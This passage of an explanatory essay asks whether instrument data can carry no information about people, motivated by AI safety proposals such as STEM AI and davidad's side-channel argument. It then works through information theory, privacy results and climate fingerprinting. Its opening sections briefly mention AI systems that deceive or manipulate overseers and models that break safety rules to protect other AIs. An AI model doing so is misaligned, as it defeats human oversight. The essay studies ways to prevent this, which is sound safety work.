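# Can physical measurement data be stripped of information about human behaviour?

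## Why would anyone want an AI that knows nothing about people?

Most large AI models learn from things people made, such as web pages, books, code, photographs and videos. A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word of human writing, and it improves partly by learning how people think, what they want and how they tend to react. Some AI safety researchers would like to know whether a capable system could do without that knowledge. One way to try would be to build a measurement-only model, an AI model that learns only from instrument readings of the physical world. Its training data would include temperatures, gas concentrations, ground vibrations and satellite measurements, but no text or pictures of people.

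People burn fuel, heat buildings, drive to work and leave lights on, and instruments pick up the effects whether or not anyone wants them to. Scientists in several fields specialise in finding these traces. So a dataset with no text about people may still contain a good deal of information about them. How much depends on the instrument, the reader's background knowledge, and what counts as knowing something about people.

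### Three proposals

The term "human model" comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual work. Much safety research tries to get such a system to do what people want by having it learn from their stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval. A system that learns this way ends up with a model of those people. Kumar and Garrabrant also apply the term to systems that imitate human thinking for other purposes. In what follows, a human model is any internal representation of how people think, choose or behave, however the system acquired it.

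Kumar and Garrabrant wanted the field to put more effort into practical designs that work without human models, alongside the designs that use them, because hardly anyone was doing so. Debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue and a human judges, depends on a human in its basic set-up, as do most other well-known schemes. They did find some work that avoids human models, such as research on containing an AI or measuring its side effects, but little of it had reached concrete engineering. They also thought researchers could make human models less likely to form by default. An AI trained in a virtual environment that a program generates by rule seems much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video.

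People check an AI's work with human judgement, so a system with a good model of that judgement could produce work that only looks good. The same knowledge would help it hide its activity or manipulate people. More recently, *AI Safety* (2026) suggested that some current misbehaviour, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs, could come from models imitating human drives they learned from human-written text.

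Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made the request more concrete with a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, to make sure that it isn't reasoning about anything outside those problems. The inspection matters because the choice of problems doesn't guarantee much by itself. Hubinger points out that even a model that reasons only about those problems could create other models that reason about things outside them.

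Hubinger sees large benefits in a STEM AI. Problems like protein folding are pure science, and solving them could cure major illnesses and earn enormous amounts of money. But a STEM AI couldn't help anyone align the next AI (that is, get it to pursue what people actually want), because that requires thinking about people. STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals with this problem.

A side-channel is an unintended route by which information escapes a computer, such as the time a calculation takes or the magnetic field around a chip. Security engineers often warn that side-channels are inevitable. In *Side-channels*, a researcher who writes as davidad (2022) accepts this warning for information that leaks out but rejects it for information that leaks in. davidad argues that developers can keep a task-specific AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry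 if they do two things.

The AI's builders should train it only on data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon had built the AI, and where atoms obeyed the Bohr model (an early, superseded picture of the atom). They also have to run the training in a sandbox with no clock, network access or randomness, and with memory that corrects its own errors. The same inputs then always produce the same result, so the result can't depend on anything else about the outside world.

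Readers of the post suggested ways that information could leak into the sandbox. One noted that rounding errors in a long sum can reveal how many processor cores shared the work. Another noted that cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in memory, which lets in a little information from outside. According to davidad, memory in large computing clusters suffers between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours. At those rates, cosmic rays would cause between one fault in 5,000 such training runs and one in about 17, and a random bit flip reveals almost nothing about life on Earth anyway. The rounding errors are harder to dismiss, but a few bits about chip design reveal very little about human psychology.

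If davidad is right, sandboxing an AI is the easy precaution, and safety depends almost entirely on the other one, choosing its inputs carefully. The model case is a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. A simulator of Newtonian physics filled with randomly shaped objects would be more useful but somewhat riskier. davidad calls large collections of web text and online video "not careful", and doesn't think AI labs take either precaution by default.

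### Why instrument readings, and why not textbooks

None of these proposals names instrument readings as the training data, but training on them would be a small extension. The reason to do so becomes clear when one looks for data a STEM AI could learn from.

The scientific literature is the obvious place for a model to learn science, but a model that reads enough of it will also learn a lot about the people who wrote it. Textbooks present topics in an order that suits a confused student. Scientists write papers partly to persuade reviewers, and in them they thank their funders and play down whatever went wrong.

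Cutting the prose and keeping the bare problems only partly removes information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even highly abstract tasks like puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. If all the words were taken out of a few thousand school physics exam questions, the numbers would still tend to cancel neatly, because somebody wanted a seventeen-year-old to finish in ten minutes. From that alone, a model could form a rough idea of how much arithmetic people can manage. Hubinger's "abstract problems" have the same weakness, because someone would need to write them.

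Go and simulated physics mostly avoid the problem of teaching an AI about people. But a simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put in, so it is a poor source of new discoveries about the real atmosphere or a real protein. Instrument readings seem to avoid both problems. Nobody wrote them to be read, they carry information about the world that no programmer had to know beforehand, and enormous archives of them exist.

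Engineers already train models this way, though not to keep AI ignorant of people. Most AI weather models have learned from reanalysis data, which blends observations with the output of a physics simulation. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) examines a global weather model trained only on observations. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) calls this approach an important research frontier, but also notes that observations are sparse in places and vary in type and accuracy, and that it is difficult to capture the full state of the Earth system from them without a physics-based model to fill the gaps.

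Another case comes from particle accelerators. *SensOFormer* (2026) trained a model on sensor readings from several of these machines, including the Large Hadron Collider, by corrupting or hiding parts of the record and having the model reconstruct them. The reconstructions improved with a bigger model and more data, so scale seems to help with sensor readings, at least on that task. Both systems are specialists, not AGIs, but they show that a model can learn something useful from readings alone. People also switch accelerators on, adjust them and repair them, so the readings are not free of human influence.

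Selecting training data for safety is already established practice, in a milder form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as an effective protection against some unwanted capabilities, and gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at helping with harmful biology. Removing information about people is a much bigger job than removing a single topic like this, because people turn up in every topic.

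*The Case for Scientist AI*, from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, instead proposes keeping the human material and labelling it. LawZero would enter direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematics as facts, and everything else as "communication acts", records of who said something, where and when. One of its examples of a factual statement is the average temperature of Zagreb in 2024. But that temperature may partly reflect human activity. IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the UN climate panel's report on physical science, notes that cities are warmer than the countryside around them, partly because of heat that human activities generate directly. This doesn't undermine LawZero's plan, which only has to separate facts from claims, but it would matter to anyone who hoped the facts would contain no information about people.

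### A seismometer that records rush hour

In 2015 a research institute in Barcelona put a seismometer, an instrument for recording earthquakes, in its basement, mainly to show the public how seismology works. Díaz, Ruiz and colleagues (2017), in *Urban Seismology*, studied what else it had recorded. In the frequency band they linked to traffic, the shaking was about twice as strong on working days as at weekends, with a clear peak during the morning rush hour. It also rose and fell in a regular two-minute cycle from early morning until about half past ten at night.

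A human signal is a pattern in a dataset that would be different if people had behaved differently, whether or not anyone meant to leave it or has noticed it. This definition overlaps with davidad's rule about inputs but is less strict. Taken literally, davidad's rule excludes practically every real measurement, because atoms in the other universe behave differently, whereas a human signal concerns only the differences that people make.

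Finding such a signal takes two steps, which climate scientists call detection and attribution. Detection means showing that a change in a record is too large to be natural variability, the fluctuation the record would show with no human influence. The IPCC counts a change as detected if chance fluctuations would be unlikely to produce it (with a probability below 10%, for example). Detection does not explain why the change happened. In attribution, analysts assess how much each possible cause contributed and state how confident they are.

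In Barcelona, detection meant noticing that the two-minute cycle stood out from the background. For attribution, the researchers first ruled out machines near the sensor, such as fridges and air-conditioning units. They then checked the traffic lights on Avinguda Diagonal, a main road about 150 metres away. The lights gave traffic on the avenue 90 seconds and the side street 30, which add up to the two minutes in the record.

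Nobody could have identified the traffic lights from the seismometer data alone. They are an outside label, meaning knowledge that is absent from the measurements and that an analyst brings in to interpret them. So are the words "weekend" and "rush hour". The researchers also linked two narrow spikes to traffic before and after football matches at FC Barcelona's stadium, which required knowing when the matches were. Without these labels, all that remains is a vibration that repeats every seven days, stronger on five of them than on the other two, with a peak early in each strong day. A measurement-only model would have only this pattern, and learning it would help the model predict the next day's shaking.

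### Five levels of knowledge

"Knowing about people" can mean anything from noticing an odd rhythm in the ground to understanding how to win someone's trust. It helps to split it into five levels:

1. Something non-natural is present. The record contains a pattern that natural variability can't account for. The seven-day rhythm is a good candidate, because no tide or season lasts exactly a week.
2. Where people are and how many of them there are. This amounts to a population map, however rough.
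3. Their schedules: when they work, travel, sleep and take time off.
4. Their institutions, meaning the organisations and rules behind the schedules. Barcelona's metro stops at midnight from Monday to Thursday, runs until two on Friday night and doesn't stop at all on Saturday night. The seismometer picks up those hours. That a transport authority sets them is a further piece of knowledge.
5. Their psychology: what people want and believe, how they make choices, which mistakes they tend to make and how someone might fool them.

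The list runs from physical traces to the mind, but a dataset can contain more information about a later level than an earlier one. The Barcelona record contains a lot of information about schedules (level 3) but little about head counts (level 2), because a single sensor can't easily distinguish a few nearby vehicles from many distant ones.

The proposals mostly concern the items at the bottom of the list. Kumar and Garrabrant fear manipulation by a system with a good psychological model of humans, and psychology is the first thing davidad promises to keep out. A model that has detected the seven-day week has learned something about people, but nothing yet that would help it deceive them. The leak becomes serious for these proposals if a model can infer facts about institutions and minds from rhythms and locations without labels.

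## What would it take for data to say nothing about people?

davidad's rule in *Side-channels*, that training inputs should be just as likely in a universe with octopus minds and different atoms, has an exact mathematical version. Let X stand for the dataset and H for how people behave. The rule requires every possible dataset to have the same probability whatever people are like:

p(x | h) = p(x), for every dataset x and every way of behaving h

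The left-hand side is the probability of getting dataset x if people behave in way h. When the equation holds, X and H are statistically independent, so nobody can learn anything about H by studying X.

davidad mentions only one alternative universe, but the rule isn't much use unless it holds for every way people might have been. Physics can stay as it is, since a human signal depends only on what people do.

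Even though there is only one Earth, an observer who hasn't seen its temperature records yet can assign them probabilities by considering many possible worlds. davidad has in mind a "Solomonoff-style prior", which covers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs.

H also has to mean people's habits, including how they respond to their surroundings, rather than everything they did. People react to the weather, so an old rainfall record is statistically tied to harvests and migrations even if nobody altered the rain. If H included everything people did, rainfall records would not be independent of it. They can be independent of people's habits, because the rainfall record would look the same if people with other habits had lived through the same droughts.

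Data can also be statistically independent of human behaviour that affects it. Weather is chaotic, so a different rush hour in Barcelona might eventually change which day it rains in Lisbon. But if the chance of rain on each day stays the same, the Lisbon record contains no information about the rush hour.

Data from Go self-play contains almost no information about people. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses no human data, only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. But people chose the rules and the size of the board, so a little information about people still gets in. The same is true of a Newtonian simulator full of random shapes, because somebody had to choose the strength of gravity and the rigidity of the objects.

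Measurements of the real Earth contain information about people. If Barcelona had a six-day week, its seismometer would record a six-day rhythm. That information is in the data themselves, so a sandbox can't keep it out.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Since real measurements fail the test, it helps to know by how much. The standard measure is mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

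I(X;H) = the average of log₂ [ p(x,h) / ( p(x) p(h) ) ]

The fraction compares how often x and h occur together with how often they would if X and H were independent. If X and H are independent, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and I(X;H) = 0. Otherwise I(X;H) is positive. Base-2 logarithms give I(X;H) in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

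At an imaginary seismic station, working days are on average 1 decibel (dB) noisier than weekends, which means about 26% more power. The noise also varies from day to day for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 dB. Someone who has lost track of the date, but knows that five days in seven are working days, has 0.86 bits of uncertainty about whether today is one. Today's reading reduces that uncertainty by about 0.016 bits on average, so the data still contain a tiny amount of information about human behaviour.

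### What processing can and can't do

Call the trained model M. If the training process gets its information about people only from X, then

I(M;H) ≤ I(X;H)

The data-processing inequality implies that a model trained only on a dataset X can't contain information about people that wasn't already in X, because anyone who has X could train the model themselves. The same holds for any other computation on the data, such as filtering or averaging.

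The inequality implies that if X is independent of H, no amount of computing power will let a model work out particular facts about people from X. davidad makes a similar point against the idea that a superintelligent model could deduce any physical fact by pure reasoning. The model can reason about possible octopus and human civilisations, but it has no evidence about which of them built it.

But the guarantee covers only particular facts. Some knowledge is true of any mind, such as when bluffing is a good strategy, and because it doesn't vary with H, it doesn't count as information about H. A model could learn it from games alone. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman, yet by the classical theory's standard measures seems to have learned almost nothing, because everything it learned follows from a short set of rules. So a model could know nothing about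 humans and still have a good general theory of how to deceive an opponent.

The guarantee also covers only the data used in the calculation. Suppose someone shuffles a year of daily readings at random and keeps a list of the original order. Neither the shuffled readings nor the list contains information about which days of the week people rest, but anyone who has both can restore the weekly pattern. So testing each dataset separately isn't enough, and a model that passes now could fail later if it is given a calendar.

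When I(X;H) is above zero, as it is for real measurements, the inequality sets an upper limit on how much information about human behaviour the model can contain. It doesn't show how close a given model will get to that limit.

### Can cleaned data still be useful?

One response is to process the data into a new version, U, that is independent of H. Random numbers would meet this condition, so *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) calls perfect privacy non-trivial only if the released data are independent of the sensitive variable and still depend on something useful.

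Sometimes private information can be removed without losing any other information. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a dataset made of two separate parts, one private and the other unrelated to it, where the unrelated part can simply be released. At the other extreme, the private variable completely determines the data, so every bit released reveals a bit of private information. An instrument reading usually falls between these extremes, because traffic and wind shake the same sensor, which records their combined effect as a single number.

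*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact condition for variables with finitely many possible values. Each data value x has a list of the probabilities of every h given that x. A useful release with zero leakage exists if and only if these lists are linearly dependent, which means that two different blends of data values lead to the same beliefs about H. One can then release only which blend the true value came from, which reveals something about X without changing beliefs about H.

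Calmon and colleagues reach an equivalent condition in a different way. They look for a function of the data whose average is the same for every value of the private variable. If one exists, it's enough to release the result of a coin toss whose bias depends on that function.

A worked example from Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, makes this easier to picture. Their variables are abstract, but imagine a sensor with four possible readings next to a factory that is either running or idle:

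| Reading | How often it occurs | Chance that the factory is running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |

Before anyone sees a reading, the chance that the factory is running is 46.25%. The best release with zero leakage replaces the four readings with three symbols, each of which can stand for either of two readings. One symbol means that the reading was 1 with probability 67.5% and 2 with probability 32.5%. The chance that the factory is running is then 0.675 × 30% + 0.325 × 80% = 46.25%. The other two symbols also give 46.25%, so an observer learns nothing from them about whether the factory is running.

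The original reading contains 1.75 bits of information, of which only about 0.13 are about the factory. This private information is mixed in with everything else, so removing it removes other information too. The release keeps 0.91 bits, a total loss of 0.84.

Asoodeh and colleagues show that such a release is always possible when the data have more possible values than the private variable, but impossible when the data are a single yes-or-no value correlated with it. An archive of measurements has an enormous number of possible values, so hiding one narrow fact, such as whether a certain factory runs a night shift, should be possible in principle. But if H covers everything about how people behave, it also has an enormous number of possible values, and the guarantee no longer applies.

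Continuous measurements can be harder still. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if a reading and a private quantity are jointly Gaussian (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) and are correlated at all, any release that reveals nothing about the private quantity also reveals nothing about the reading. This is because each reading implies a different bell curve of probabilities for the private quantity, and no two different mixtures of these curves are identical. The result changes if whoever prepares the release can also see the private quantity, because they can then subtract its effect. A climate archive would need a full record of what people did to do this.

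A second sensor can avoid the problem. If two seismometers record exactly the same traffic but different natural noise, the difference between their readings is independent of the traffic. But the match has to be exact. Whether real removal methods can get close to that is a question for later.

These results also assume that whoever prepares the release knows the joint distribution of the data and the private variable. For measurements of the Earth, they would need to know how every kind of human behaviour affects every instrument. Calmon and colleagues further assume that the recipient has no other information about the private variable, which is the same weakness as in the shuffled readings example.

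More encouragingly, they show that with many independent samples, it is possible to release something useful while leaking proportionally less and less private information, which they compare to hiding a needle in a haystack. This works when each sample has its own secret. A weekly cycle is one secret repeated in every sample, so collecting more data makes it easier to find.

### How long can a weak signal stay hidden?

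At the imaginary station, working days are d = 1 dB noisier than weekends and the daily scatter is σ = 3 dB. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the seven-day cycle exists at all. One explanation is that the average noise level never changes. The other is that it is 1 dB higher on five particular days of each week, and the observer knows which five. Each reading is a little more probable under one explanation than under the other, and the logarithm of that ratio measures the evidence. If the cycle is real and each day's scatter is independent of the last, the expected evidence per day is

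d² × (5/7) × (2/7) / (2σ²) = 1 × 0.204 / 18 ≈ 0.0113 nats

The numerator is the variance of a signal that stays at one level for five days a week and at another for the other two. A nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so the evidence comes to 0.016 bits a day. The mutual information between one reading and the type of day is also 0.016 bits, since the two calculations agree almost exactly when the signal is weak.

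Over a typical year this adds up to about 6 bits, enough to turn even odds into roughly 60 to 1. Because the evidence varies by chance, an observer who started at even odds and chose the more likely explanation would still be wrong about one time in thirteen after one year, and about one time in fifty after two. Real weekly cycles in ground vibration can be much stronger. Barcelona's was at least 3 dB, which would give nine times as much evidence per day if the scatter were the same.

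Now suppose someone filters the record and cuts the difference to 0.1 dB. Because d is squared, the evidence falls a hundredfold, to 0.06 bits a year. The observer would need a century to collect what used to take a year. A hundred filtered stations could provide the same evidence in one year, if the noise at each station is independent.

Real stations share some of their noise, because the same storm shakes many of them. If the noise at every pair of stations had a correlation of 0.1, a hundred stations would be equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and the wait would be eleven years. Shared noise can also help the observer. If a remote station records the storm but no traffic, the observer could use its data to subtract the storm from all the other recordings.

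The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the length of the cycle and which days are noisy. A measurement-only model would have to find both. Suppose it treated every period from 2 to 100 days as equally likely and, within a seven-day period, every division into noisy and quiet days as equally likely. It would then need about 14 extra bits of evidence to identify the right pattern. A little over two years of data from the unfiltered station would provide them, and the model would only have to identify the pattern once.

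So weakening a signal delays detection but does not prevent it. Unless d is exactly zero, a long enough record or enough stations will reveal a cycle that keeps going. But if an archive covers thirty years and detection would take three hundred, the cycle is still hidden for practical purposes, at least until someone adds more stations.

### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about one thing from another. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

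Their alternative is usable information, or V-information, where V is the set of prediction rules a learner can use. V-information is the improvement in average prediction score from the best rule in V for predicting H without the data to the best rule in V for predicting H with the data. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information.

At the imaginary station, the yearly average noise level contains no information about the weekly cycle, since a constant noise level could give the same average. Taking a separate average for each day of a repeating seven-day period can capture the whole cycle.

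Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can create it. Decrypting a message adds no information in the classical sense but makes it far more useful to a reader. Similarly, an engineer who sorts readings by day of the week before training may expose a pattern that a simple model could not otherwise learn.

If X and H are independent, the V-information is zero for every possible set of rules. But if one kind of model can't extract anything about people from a dataset, a more capable model still might. Xu and colleagues note that mutual information is hard to estimate when data have many dimensions. V-information is easier to estimate reliably, provided the set of rules isn't too complex. In practice, a developer can therefore test what certain models can extract, but this doesn't show that no model could extract more.

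Limited computing power can push a learner towards more abstract concepts, so a weaker learner isn't always safer. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Some patterns of cells hold together and move across the grid like objects. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rules to every cell, but one with less does better by learning what kinds of objects there are and how they behave, even though the rules contain no objects. Similarly, a measurement-only model can't simulate a city atom by atom, so it may predict the shaking better with a compact internal variable for whatever gets busy on five days out of seven.

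Even then, the model wouldn't show what the variable meant. Mutual information doesn't depend on what labels mean, so swapping "working day" and "rest day" would leave every number above unchanged. In one imaginary city, people drive to work for five days and stay at home for two. In another, they dance in the streets for five days and do quiet desk work for two. If the dancing shakes the ground exactly as much as the traffic, the two cities produce the same seismic record, and no amount of computing power could tell them apart using that record alone. Telling them apart would take an outside label, or another instrument that responds differently to cars and dancers.

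## How do scientists find a human signal in climate records?

Rush hour recurs every working day, so the seismometer in Barcelona could record it hundreds of times. Global warming has happened only once, and it is small compared with ordinary weather. In 2020 Sebastian Sippel and colleagues at ETH Zurich calculated that the years 2009 to 2018 were on average about 0.7 °C warmer than 1951 to 1980, while daily temperatures at a single place can swing by as much as 30 °C around the seasonal norm. At a typical place, the warming is only a quarter of one standard deviation of the daily fluctuations.

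But a cold spell in one region often coincides with a warm spell in another, so most of the weather cancels out in a global average. The same 0.7 °C is about two standard deviations of that average's fluctuations.

Analysts can find a human signal much more easily if they weight regions better than a plain average does. A plain average counts an area of Siberia, where winter temperatures vary widely, as heavily as an equal area of tropical ocean, where they vary little.

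### Choosing the weights

*Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (Hasselmann, 1993) splits detection into three problems: deciding what the signal should look like, estimating how the climate fluctuates naturally, and combining the measurements so that the signal stands out as clearly as possible. The paper extends a 1979 result to solve the third problem and assumes that the first two are already solved.

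Climate models usually provide those answers. These are computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans, built mostly from the laws of physics. Researchers run many simulations with rising greenhouse gases and average them. Each simulation has its own random weather, which largely cancels in the average and leaves the response they share. That response is the fingerprint, the pattern across space, height or time that a given cause should leave in a record. As a list of numbers, one for each measurement, it is called g. (Hasselmann uses the word "fingerprint" for the weights, but later researchers often use it for the pattern.)

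To estimate natural variability, researchers use control runs, which are long simulations without human emissions. Santer (2026) labels them "World without us" in *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature*. Researchers use these runs to calculate a covariance matrix, C, which shows how much each measurement fluctuates and how strongly each pair of measurements fluctuates together.

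A signal is much easier to detect if its pattern is known beforehand. For example, suppose 100 independent measurements each have a natural standard deviation of 1, and a signal of total size 3 is spread across them. An analyst who knows the signal's pattern can measure the data along it and will typically find a departure of three standard deviations, which chance produces about once in 370 tries. Without the pattern, the analyst can only square all the measurements, add them up and check whether the total is unusually large. Natural variability gives a total of about 100, give or take 14, and the signal adds only 9.

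Hasselmann's old institute, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, marked his share of the prize with *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2021*. In it, Bjorn Stevens, a director there, makes a similar point by comparing Hasselmann's work to the discovery of gravitational waves, which physicists could pick out of the noise only because they knew from theory what to look for.

With g and C in hand, the analyst gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the signal-to-noise ratio of the total is

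wᵀg / √(wᵀCw)

The top is the weighted sum of the expected signal, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the weighted noise. Hasselmann shows that the ratio is largest when

w = C⁻¹g

When the noise in each measurement is independent, this formula divides each measurement's expected signal by its noise variance.

Suppose two thermometers should both show 1 °C of warming, so g = (1, 1). One is noisy, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 °C), and the other is quiet, with a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5 °C). The formula gives the noisy thermometer a weight of 1/4 = 0.25 and the quiet one a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, whereas using the pattern itself as the weights would just add the two readings.

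| Method | Weights (noisy, quiet) | Signal | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection onto the pattern | 1, 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Quiet thermometer only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Optimal weights | 0.25, 4 | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

Plain projection does worse than throwing the noisy thermometer away. With the optimal weights the noisy thermometer helps, but only slightly.

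The noisy thermometer becomes much more useful if the two thermometers share some of their noise. If the correlation between their noise is 0.9, the formula gives the noisy thermometer a negative weight, about a fifth the size of the quiet one's. The analyst then uses it mainly to subtract shared weather, and the ratio rises to 3.6. The remote seismometer that records the storm but not the traffic works in the same way.

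The measurements can come from different years as well as different places. Hasselmann finds that if natural variability is mostly slow drift, the best way to detect a steady trend is to put most of the weight on measurements near the beginning and end of the record.

C is hard to estimate. A global map with 2,592 grid cells has about 3.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and even thousands of years of simulation don't provide enough data to estimate them all accurately. The estimates tend to understate the variance of the patterns that vary least, so the formula gives those patterns too much weight. Hasselmann avoids this problem by leaving them out of the calculation.

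### From detection to attribution

A high signal-to-noise ratio only helps with detection. For attribution, analysts have to compare possible causes, and they usually do this with a regression:

x = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + natural variability

Here x is the list of observations, and each g is the fingerprint of one cause, such as greenhouse gases, volcanoes or the Sun. Each β is a scaling factor. If it is 0, that cause's fingerprint is absent from the observations, and if it is 1, the effect is as large as the simulations predicted. Analysts choose the factors that make the remainder look as much as possible like natural variability.

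Suppose the noisy thermometer shows 3 °C of warming and the quiet one 1.2 °C. With a single fingerprint, the best scaling factor is

β = (0.25 × 3 + 4 × 1.2) / 4.25 = 1.31

with a standard error of 1/√4.25 = 0.49. This is 2.7 standard errors above 0, so the analyst has detected the signal. It is also well within one standard error of 1, so its size agrees with the prediction.

The analyst then tests the residual, the part that the fingerprint doesn't explain. Subtracting 1.31 from each reading leaves 1.69 and −0.11. Dividing the square of each number by its noise variance and adding the results gives 0.76. Natural variability would give 1 on average, so the residual doesn't seem to need another explanation.

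If the noisy thermometer had shown 3 °C of cooling instead, the scaling factor would be 0.95, even closer to the prediction. But the residual would score 4.2, and natural variability produces a score that high only about 4% of the time. The analyst should suspect that another cause is involved or that the estimate of C is wrong.

When there are several candidate causes, their fingerprints must differ enough for the regression to separate them. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere and cools the upper atmosphere, while a brighter Sun would warm both. If each effect is equally large at both heights, the patterns are (1, −1) for carbon dioxide and (1, 1) for the Sun. Readings of +0.2 °C in the lower atmosphere and −0.8 °C in the upper atmosphere then split into 0.5 of the carbon dioxide pattern and −0.3 of the solar one, which means a slightly dimmer Sun. Real studies need many more measurements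 than causes, because two causes can fit any two readings perfectly and leave no residual to test.

Hegerl, Hasselmann and colleagues explain in *Multi-fingerprint detection and attribution analysis* that a single fingerprint is best for detecting a change, but testing whether the change is consistent with different causes takes several at once. Researchers still use the multi-fingerprint approach. *Human-induced temperature rise is driving Africa towards drought-prone climatic conditions* applies a version with 22 climate models to separate human from natural influences on African temperatures.

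### Why the upper stratosphere is so informative

The troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, contains nearly all the weather. Jeevanjee (2026), in *Stratospheric cooling explained*, describes the stratosphere, which lies above it and extends to about 50 kilometres, as almost weatherless. The stratosphere's temperature depends mainly on how much ultraviolet light ozone absorbs and how much infrared radiation carbon dioxide emits to space. Extra carbon dioxide traps heat near the ground, but in the stratosphere it increases the emission to space, so the air there cools. Each doubling of carbon dioxide cools the top of the stratosphere by about 10 °C and the bottom by close to zero.

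The upper stratosphere is therefore like the quiet thermometer, but with a larger signal. It cools instead of warming, so its measurements get a negative weight. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, added satellite measurements from 25 to 50 kilometres to a fingerprint study that had previously covered only lower altitudes. The signal-to-noise ratio rose fivefold. Because evidence grows with the square of that ratio, the data with the extra layer provides about 25 times as much evidence.

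The layer cooled by 1 to 2 °C between 1986 and 2022. Its natural fluctuations are smaller, and they warm some regions while cooling others, so they seldom resemble cooling at every latitude.

Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, asked how early someone could have detected human influence on the climate. They imagined that accurate global measurements of atmospheric temperature had begun in 1860, and used simulations from current climate models in place of the missing data. For each year, they scored how closely the temperature pattern matched the human fingerprint. They then checked when the upward trend in that score became too large for natural variability to explain.

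The human signal in the stratosphere would have been detectable by about 1885, a year before Carl Benz patented his petrol car, or by 1894 with measurements from the northern mid-latitudes alone. According to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, carbon dioxide rose by only 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024. The warming of the troposphere, where human and natural patterns look more alike, doesn't become detectable until the second half of the twentieth century.

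Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for ozone. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, they date the first detectable human effect to about two decades before scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985.

These dates depend on the imaginary observer of 1885 having modern climate models as well as good thermometers. The models provide both the fingerprint and the control runs. Someone with only the same 25 years of temperatures would have seen a slight cooling, mixed with the effects of the solar cycle and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and would have had little reason to think it unusual.

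### A dispute about the lower stratosphere

In July 2025 a working group at the US Department of Energy disputed the fingerprint. It claimed that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, contrary to the simulations and the pattern expected from human influence.

Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) replied in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that the middle and upper stratosphere had kept cooling strongly. Cooling did slow this century in the layer between roughly 15 and 20 kilometres. But ozone loss had caused part of the earlier cooling there, and the ozone layer began to recover after a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, restricted ozone-destroying chemicals. Current climate models reproduce this slowdown.

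That reply covered only global averages. The researchers then tested the full pattern (abstract reprinted in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #36 2026*, 2026). The Department's report gave no data for its claim, but the claim seems to have come from an unpublished graph of the tropical lower stratosphere. According to RealClimate's *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), the graph showed warming of about 0.27 °C per decade, while the correct satellite trends are within 0.1 °C per decade of zero. John Christy, a member of the working group, confirmed that the plotted data were wrong. With the correct data, the researchers found the human fingerprint in the tropics with high confidence.

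Even a correct graph of that layer would have been weak evidence against the fingerprint. RealClimate notes that both the simulated and the observed trends there are indistinguishable from those in control runs. Optimal weighting would therefore give the layer little influence on the result.

### Detecting climate change in one day of weather

Fingerprint studies traditionally look for trends over decades. Sippel and colleagues tried to do it with a single day's map.

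The researchers took daily temperatures from 24 climate models, covering 14,100 simulated years between 1870 and 2100, and sampled three days from each month. That gave them 507,600 maps, each with 2,592 grid cells. After removing the normal seasonal cycle, they trained a linear formula to predict a year's global average temperature from the map for a single day in that year.

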